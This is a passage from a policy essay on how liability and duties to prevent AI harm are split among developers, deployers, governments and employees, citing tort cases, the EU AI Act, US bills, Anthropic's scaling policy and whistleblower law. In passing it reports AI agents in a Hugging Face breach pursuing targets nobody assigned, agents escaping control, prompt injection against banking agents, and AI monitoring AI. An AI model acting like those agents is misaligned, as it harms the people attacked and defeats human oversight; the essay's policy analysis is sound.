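A manufacturer may also have to warn about dangers it discovers after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability imposes this duty when a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

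- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them

A developer that sells access through accounts can easily identify and reach its deployers, but one that has published its weights may not know who is running them. The AI LEAD Act is narrower than section 10, because a claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. A hosted model arguably never leaves the developer's control, so courts would have to decide what this condition means.

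Sometimes a warning to the next party in the chain is enough. Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug normally has to warn only the doctor, because the doctor understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. The rule doesn't apply where nobody performs that role. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass clinic, where no doctor considered each person's case. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure warnings reached the people being vaccinated.

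Companies that supply materials in bulk have a similar defence, since they can't label every product that will eventually contain their sand or chemicals. *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) shows its limits. Special Electric had supplied raw asbestos to Johns-Manville, and a worker who handled Johns-Manville's pipes developed cancer. The California Supreme Court said that a supplier meets its duty to warn if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to warn others, and has either warned the buyer or knows that the buyer understands the danger. Johns-Manville was a very experienced asbestos company, but that alone didn't prove that Special Electric had relied on it to warn others, so the jury's verdict against Special Electric stood.

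By analogy, an AI developer could leave warning end users to a deployer that understands the model and can be expected to pass on what it learns. A hospital group with its own testing team might qualify, but a shop that adds a chatbot to its website would not.

Warning users does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Telling criminals that a model can find flaws in grid software could attract them to it. A warning to the deployer is more useful, because the deployer can then check its customers and watch their accounts. A warning also doesn't excuse a bad design. Under the official commentary on the Restatement, a seller that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, rather than warn about it and leave a significant risk in place.

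### Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. A "provider", roughly a developer, puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The Act divides duties in most detail for high-risk systems, which include safety components for running electricity and water supplies. Once these rules apply, a provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee it, and write instructions for its use. A deployer will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed will have to stop using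 it and tell the provider and the authorities.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company that adapts an office tool to control a water plant therefore takes on the provider's duties and can't shift responsibility to the original maker.

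The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by use, much as Ng later recommended. During the negotiations, legislators added duties for providers of general-purpose models. These providers must tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

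The EU therefore relies mainly on developers to protect against catastrophic misuse, even though much of the Act still regulates uses. In the invented grid attack, the security firm's agent would probably not count as high-risk, since a tool for testing networks is not a safety component of the grid. Article 26, the Act's main list of deployer duties, would then not have required the firm to monitor the agent or act on its analyst's note.

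### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, which US Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would impose duties on both developers and operators of AI agents for one kind of harm, hacking by those agents. According to MeriTalk, it would apply provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue developers or operators to stop violations.

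In criminal law, "recklessly" usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is doubtful whether a program can do that. In a *Washington Post* article quoted by MeriTalk, Hawley applied the word to people, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If a company took every sensible precaution and its agent still broke into a hospital's network, the company would not be liable under Hawley's description, but it might be if the test is how the agent behaved.

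If recklessness refers to the operator, the bill is stricter on developers. The security firm in the grid attack had a warning on file that nobody had read, which looks careless but perhaps not reckless. The developer could be liable merely because it had reason to know what its model could do and a court found its safeguards unreasonable.

The bill was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among measures relevant to the incoming Congress. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators would have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring also mention the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the federal standards agency NIST write standards for organisations that use agents. These standards would help a court decide what a careful operator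 should have done. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would require real-time records of what each agent did. Such records could help show whether the agent or its user had caused a loss.

### Two-sided precaution

An economic argument also supports giving both developers and deployers a reason to be careful. Economists call precaution "bilateral" when each of two parties can reduce the risk of the same accident. Suppose a model for testing networks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 billion blackout, an expected harm of $10 million. The developer can add a safeguard for $1 million, and the deployer can monitor its customers for $500,000.

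| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer's safeguard only | $1m | $4m | $5m |
| Deployer's monitoring only | $0.5m | $5m | $5.5m |
| Both | $1.5m | $1m | $2.5m |

If only the developer has to pay for harm, it will add the safeguard, because spending $1 million avoids $6 million of expected harm. The deployer will have no reason to spend anything, so the total cost will be $5 million. If only the deployer has to pay, it will monitor, the developer will skip the safeguard, and the total will be $5.5 million. If Calabresi's test were used to choose just one party, that party would be the developer, and the total would be $5 million instead of the $2.5 million possible if both acted.

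Now suppose the developer remains liable, but a deployer that fails to monitor must pay for the resulting extra harm. With the developer's safeguard in place, failing to monitor raises the expected harm from $1 million to $4 million, so the deployer will spend $0.5 million on monitoring to avoid $3 million in expected liability. The developer still has a reason to add its safeguard, which now cuts the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. Total cost falls to $2.5 million, of which the developer bears $2 million and the deployer $0.5 million. A smaller penalty would also work, because the deployer will monitor as long as not monitoring would cost it more than $0.5 million, or an eighth of the $4 million expected harm.

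A developer with sole liability could try to reach the same result by contract. The deployer's monitoring would save the developer $3 million, so the developer could offer a discount to customers that monitor, or cut off those that don't. This might work with one large customer, but a developer with thousands would have to check that each was monitoring. Even under the Future of Life Institute's bill, which exempts deployers, negligence law could give them a reason to monitor.

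If monitoring reduced the remaining harm only from $4 million to $3.7 million, it would cost more than the $300,000 it saved, and the deployer should not have to do it.

### What deployers cannot see

Monitoring is useful only if the deployer can tell when something is going wrong. A company that buys access to a hosted model can see the model's inputs and outputs but can't examine its training, and the developer may replace the model with a new version at any time.

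The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, argues that AI agents should not yet have access to financial accounts. One of its concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A successful attack could empty an account, and the institute thinks models' training does not protect them nearly well enough against this. But some American banks want customers who give agents access to their accounts to bear the loss, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. A customer can refuse to use an agent but can't make it more resistant to attack. FedScoop also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators liable.

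Even companies with technical staff may struggle to supervise their agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. He explained that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A small deployer would probably have to buy its monitoring system as well as its agent, perhaps from the same developer, and would then depend on two products it couldn't inspect.

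These are good reasons to limit a deployer's duty to what it controls. But a deployer doesn't have to understand how a model was trained to decide which passwords to give an agent, which networks the agent can reach, or whether a person must approve before the agent shuts down a pump. The analyst in the invented attack recognised the danger from the customer's behaviour alone.

Liability can also give deployers a reason to demand better information. Norhashim notes that banks, which are directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems, have begun to negotiate specific terms with developers. Most deployers have much less bargaining power.

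### Contracts that push risk onto the weaker party

A small business usually has to accept the developer's standard contract or do without the model. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed large provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Changing supplier may not help if all suppliers offer similar terms. Norhashim points out that laws on unfair contract terms limit how far a company can pass its risks to customers by contract.

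Such a clause does not bind people who never agreed to it, so a family that lost someone in the blackout could still sue the developer. But a contract that also made the deployer reimburse the developer could undo a law that had divided liability sensibly, because the deployer would end up paying for everything until its money ran out. In the worked example, a deployer with enough money would then monitor while the developer skipped its safeguard, at a total cost of $5.5 million.

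The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. A deployer would generally be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer on request, if the developer was a party to the case and could pay.

The deployer loses this protection when the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, because the deployer may then be liable in its place. The deployer could try to recover the money from the developer, but that right would be worth little in these cases. The rule gives businesses a reason to buy from solvent developers with assets in the United States, but it would sometimes make an innocent deployer pay for a defect it could not have found. The bill also has no penalty for a deployer that fails to monitor a model but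 doesn't modify or misuse it. Unless victims could still sue that deployer under state negligence law, the bill would produce the $5 million result in the worked example, because only the developer would have a reason to take care.

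## The case for placing the duty on governments

The main argument for placing the duty on governments is that only a government can make every company in its territory take the same precautions at the same time. A company that delays a model until it has better safeguards may lose customers and staff to a company that doesn't wait, and the dangerous capability may reach the public anyway. Liability can make a developer and its customers more careful, but it does little about rivals that courts cannot reach. Governments seldom create the risk and usually know less about it than the developer, but the duty also fits their role, since people have governments partly to protect them from violence and disaster.

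### The race between developers

Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both waited for better safeguards. If only one waits, the other takes $4 billion of business from it. Every early release also costs each company an expected $3 billion, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A $10bn, B $10bn | A $3bn, B $11bn |
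| A releases early | A $11bn, B $3bn | A $4bn, B $4bn |

A earns $1 billion more by releasing early whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore release early and earn $4 billion instead of $10 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* applies the term to proposals for slowing AI development. A $2 billion fine for early release would make waiting the better choice for each company, and neither would pay it if both waited. Neither company can impose such a fine on the other.

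The result changes if B is in another country and only A faces the fine. A then waits and earns $3 billion, while B releases early and earns $11 billion. The public faces one early release instead of two, but A's country loses business to B's. American politicians worry about losing business to China in this way. A national law is therefore easier to defend when the leading companies are all in one country. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind to overtake them soon. If he is right, the United States could slow its own companies for a while without losing its lead.

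### "Others would build it anyway"

Developers can use the same reasoning to excuse carrying on. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary safety rules. It used to include a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

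Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up its promise to pause because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

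The prediction may be wrong about timing, because a rival might take another year to build an equally dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Companies can also accept some delay on their own. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both told the public they had slowed development over safety concerns, and both resumed after adding safeguards.

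Another problem is that every developer can make the same prediction. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. The prediction then comes true partly because they all acted on it.

Even if a developer is right that a competitor would do the same work, that excuses less than developers might hope. A man who sells a gun to a customer he knows is planning a murder is still to blame, even if the shop next door would have sold one too. The other shop's willingness to sell affects whether his refusal would save the victim, but not whether he should call the police, and it is a poor reason for not compensating the family. Likewise, competition might excuse a developer from stopping work, but not from warning people about what it has found.

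Competition does not excuse a company from taking precautions that it can take alone at reasonable cost. In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its existing safeguards, mainly to prevent its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, by itself and at reasonable cost. It doubted that it could do the same for more capable models. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. A company has a much better excuse for lacking safeguards that it cannot introduce alone, and its inability to do so is also a reason for governments to get involved.

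Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model under some conditions. It would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build one, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay to match its competitors' safety if it had strong evidence that all of them could show they had contained the risk. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. A regulator with access to every developer could check much more easily.

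### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked for the coordination that the February policy had treated as missing. He wanted to slow down because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

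He proposed three steps for "pacing the frontier", also the title of an open letter by AI company employees. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

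Competition law could make it difficult for AI developers to agree to pause development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell as illegal without considering their reasons. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to pause could fall under this rule. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not be an acceptable one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Act. A pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties to work, but these would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

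Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at defined levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A government that forbids companies from agreeing among themselves to protect the public has more reason to protect the public itself. The moral reasoning is similar to that behind the English exception for people who prevent others from stepping in, though no court is likely to extend that exception to a legislature.

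There are also good reasons to forbid agreements between AI companies to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. An agreement that froze companies in their present positions would benefit the leader, however sincere its chief executive was. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control the pace of development. Amodei still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first.

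### What states owe one another

International law already requires states to warn each other of some dangers. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court relied partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

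Britain had to prove that Albania knew about the mines, since a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory. The judges accepted indirect evidence because a foreign victim cannot easily collect evidence in another state's territory. Albania had been watching the coast closely, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. By analogy, a government that learned that AI agents run by one of its companies were attacking a neighbour's hospitals would have to warn the neighbour. Its duty would be less clear if it had merely failed to monitor the company.

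After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, requires a state to "forthwith" notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety.

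The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international public health emergency. The state must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The 24 hours start only once the state has made the assessment, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly. To reduce this problem, the organisation can also receive reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

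No comparable treaty covers AI incidents in general. An AI treaty could borrow the health questions, but its drafters would have to decide whether to cover near misses inside a laboratory. These may be the most useful warnings and the ones a government most wants to keep secret. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline lets one government warn the other quickly, but each can decide whether to call unless they also agree on which incidents to report and how soon.

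States have a duty to prevent harm as well as to warn of it. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ described a duty to prevent significant environmental harm with "due diligence". A state has to use the means available to it, but it doesn't have to guarantee success. The standard is higher for states with greater capabilities, and a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. The ICJ also found that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the same problem. "Others would build it anyway" would therefore be a weak defence for a government too.

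The opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment. To apply it to AI, a court would have to accept that an AI-enabled attack is sufficiently like pollution, although the older *Corfu Channel* principle is not limited to the environment. Enforcement is also weak, because the ICJ can only decide disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Albania accepted it in *Corfu Channel* but paid Britain nothing until the 1990s.

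### What states owe their own people

European human rights law can require governments to protect people from being killed by others, as well as not to kill people themselves. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, after the school had repeatedly told the police about the teacher's behaviour. The European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crime, but that this duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The family lost on this point because the police had not had enough evidence of such a risk at the time.

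*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned something closer to an industrial disaster. In 1991, experts warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where people had built homes nearby without permission. The authorities did not install the equipment needed to prevent this, and in 1993 an explosion buried homes and killed 39 people. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that states must have laws that protect people from dangerous activities, including private ones, and must inform the public about the danger. The victims didn't have to show that officials had foreseen a threat to them individually.

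In the hypothetical attack on a power grid, *Osman* would do little to help the families, because the cybersecurity agency knew of no particular people at risk. *Öneryıldız* would help more, because the agency had received a tip about the flaw in a dangerous installation, and the families could argue that it should have read the tip. The agency might answer that it receives thousands of tips and that a ten-day delay was not unreasonable.

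The American Constitution offers much less. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers in Wisconsin had recorded repeated signs that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the guarantee of due process restrains the government from harming people but does not generally require it to protect them from each other. A duty may arise if the state has someone in custody, and some lower courts also recognize one where officials made the danger worse.

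The United States imposes a narrow duty to warn on its intelligence agencies. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, an agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. Officials can waive it, for example if the victim already knows, if there is no reasonable way to deliver the warning, or if delivering it would unduly endanger intelligence sources or operations.

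The United States has applied this policy even to adversaries. In March 2024, it warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and the White House later cited its duty to warn. President Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. The warning achieved little because the Russian government did not act on it effectively.

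The directive's main weakness for AI is that it covers only intentional violence. An agency that learned of a plan to use AI to murder someone would have to warn the target. If it learned that a company's AI agents were out of control, or that a model could disable hospital equipment, the directive might not apply, because nobody would have intended to hurt anyone. The directive also gives victims no right to sue. Extending it to credible threats of catastrophic harm, intended or not, would be a modest change and would not require an agency to regulate AI.

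### Powers to stop a dangerous model

Warnings are not enough if developers ignore them, and the European Union has the clearest powers to make them act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The recall power is designed for models on the European market, so it is less useful against a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory.

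The most detailed American proposal, the Frontier Act, does cover internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or violent crime while poorly supervised, or escaping control.

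Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice if there was no time to give it, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs.

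The bill gives the government the power, but not the duty, to intervene. The secretary "may issue an emergency order", and must lift any order once the danger has passed. The strictest obligation before an order falls on the licensed private organisations that would check the largest developers. If one of them decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who would not have to act. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

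Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after an incident. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

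Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and give the government power to enforce it. Reuters reported on 11 September that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products. Nobody had publicly defined "reasonable". Without a definition, the courts would have to answer the questions that already make negligence claims against developers hard to win.

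#### Trump's refusal

On 14 September, President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He also argued that the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

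Some evidence supports the point about existing powers. Axios reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June 2026, and that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. The government could evidently stop a model without a new statute. But prosecution usually comes after the harm, and the hacking law fits poorly when no person directed the attack. An improvised power also gives developers no clear standard to meet beforehand and gives the public no assurance that officials will use it again.

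The obstacle remains even though Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans. Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. By 26 November she had published a summary of the rewrite but not its text.

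### Governments know less than developers

A government cannot act on a danger it doesn't know about, and the developer nearly always learns of it first. The White House's current arrangement for reviewing new models gives officials up to 30 days of early access, but companies take part voluntarily. Laws requiring companies to report hazards would help, as would evaluators working inside the laboratories.

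Better access would not settle every question, because the developers are often unsure themselves. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use them to show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. A secretary who had to find an "imminent" catastrophe before acting might not get the evidence in time. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the Frontier Act, wants the government to have milder powers that it could use earlier to make companies close gaps in their protections. That seems sensible, since an official will more readily order a company to fix a weak safeguard than to shut down its main product.

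### Slow laws and fast orders

Congress is slow even when its members agree. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but House leaders had brought none of them to the floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Once enacted, the Frontier Act would allow 180 days for writing its main rules. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace, the length would nearly triple while officials wrote the rules.

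A legislature can write a general standard without foreseeing every danger and let officials issue orders under it, as governments do with unsafe food or aircraft. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order under the Frontier Act within hours. The slowness of legislation is therefore a reason to pass a broad law before an emergency, and for companies to adopt voluntary standards in the meantime, as Amodei proposed. It is a weak reason to leave the duty with companies permanently, because they face the same competitive pressure every time they release a model.

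### Conflicts of interest

Governments also want to win the AI race, since powerful models may benefit their economies and armed forces. The official who can suspend a model may belong to an administration that wants it released. Personal interests can also affect an official's decisions. The Frontier Act would give the power to suspend a model to the commerce secretary. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether holdings in the chipmaker Nvidia associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though the investigation has not established that they did. An administration could also misuse the power to suspend models to punish a company it disliked.

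Court review protects companies from unjustified orders, but it does not protect the public if the secretary wrongly decides not to act. Under the Frontier Act, Congress would receive copies of the orders, along with reports on how the secretary used the power. Publishing each referral the secretary declined, with reasons but without dangerous technical details, would be more useful. Giving several authorities overlapping powers would also help, because a conflict of interest in one would not stop the others from acting. This is a reason to prefer Trahan's revision to the original Frontier Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

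### Legal immunity

If a government fails in its duty, victims may be unable to sue it. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, people can bring many negligence claims against the United States, but not over a "discretionary function", roughly a policy choice that the law leaves to officials' judgment. A decision not to suspend a model under the Frontier Act would probably qualify. The bill would also protect the private organisations that check developers, allowing victims to sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and only with clear and convincing proof. If an organisation and the secretary both carelessly overlooked a dangerous model, only the developer might have to pay.

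One reason for immunity is that officials who could be sued over every model they failed to stop might stop too many. Another is that taxpayers would pay the damages. But immunity does not have to cover every failure. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

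Congress could use the same distinction for AI. It could leave the decision to suspend a model to the secretary's judgment, but require the secretary to read every referral, decide on it by a fixed deadline and warn the operators of any infrastructure at risk. An official who missed the deadline could not claim that the delay was an exercise of judgment. Victims would still have to prove that a timely decision or warning would have prevented the harm.

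## The case for placing duties on employees, scientists and citizens

When a developer or deployer learns of a danger before the government does, it is usually because an employee noticed it. If knowledge creates a duty, the duty falls on that employee. Scientists who develop the methods behind a model are also connected to the risk, because they help create it. Most citizens know little about any particular model and had no part in building it, so a duty on them needs a different justification.

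### Employees who know of a danger

In the hypothetical attack on a power grid, a phone call from the security firm's analyst to the grid operator might have saved several hundred people. Someone who can prevent deaths with so little effort should do so, and an employee who is the only person aware of the danger cannot rely on anyone else to make the call.

Speaking up can end a career in a small industry, so the philosopher Richard De George set demanding conditions for it in his textbook *Business Ethics*. An employee may go public if a product threatens serious harm and they have already tried their superiors and the company's other channels. They are obliged to go public only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure will work. Few AI researchers could meet the last two conditions, because experts disagree about what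 tests of dangerous capabilities prove. A warning delayed until the evidence would convince everyone might come too late.

Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that the duty comes instead from complicity. On this view, a person must speak when his own work contributes to a serious wrong and will keep doing so unless he reveals it. An engineer who trained a dangerous model would therefore have a duty that an accountant who overheard the test results would not. De George would treat them alike if they had the same evidence. Excusing the accountant completely would be odd with hundreds of lives at stake, but the engineer should be willing to risk more.

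Employees also owe their employer confidentiality and some loyalty, and these duties serve more than the company's interests. A researcher who publishes a way around a model's safeguards gives instructions to attackers, and a worried employee may be wrong about a problem that a colleague could explain. These risks are reasons to choose the recipient carefully and reveal no more than necessary, but they hardly justify keeping a danger from a manager or regulator who could stop it. The French hospital doctor's conviction rested on similar reasoning, since medical secrecy prevented him from going to the authorities but not from telling the hospital's management.

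### The "Right to Warn" letter

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks were not yet illegal.

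The letter asked AI companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risk, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. Its boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Employees would have to judge when those channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that someone would publish a trade secret or a dangerous technique too soon.

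### Who has protection now

Lawmakers have since met some of these demands, but the protection depends on where a person works and what their job is.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers and others with a work-related connection, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors of almost any business |
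| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act | AI-related breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
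| In force | Since January 2026 | For AI Act breaches, from August 2026 | No |

#### California

SB 53 has the narrowest coverage of the three. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The protections also exclude engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.

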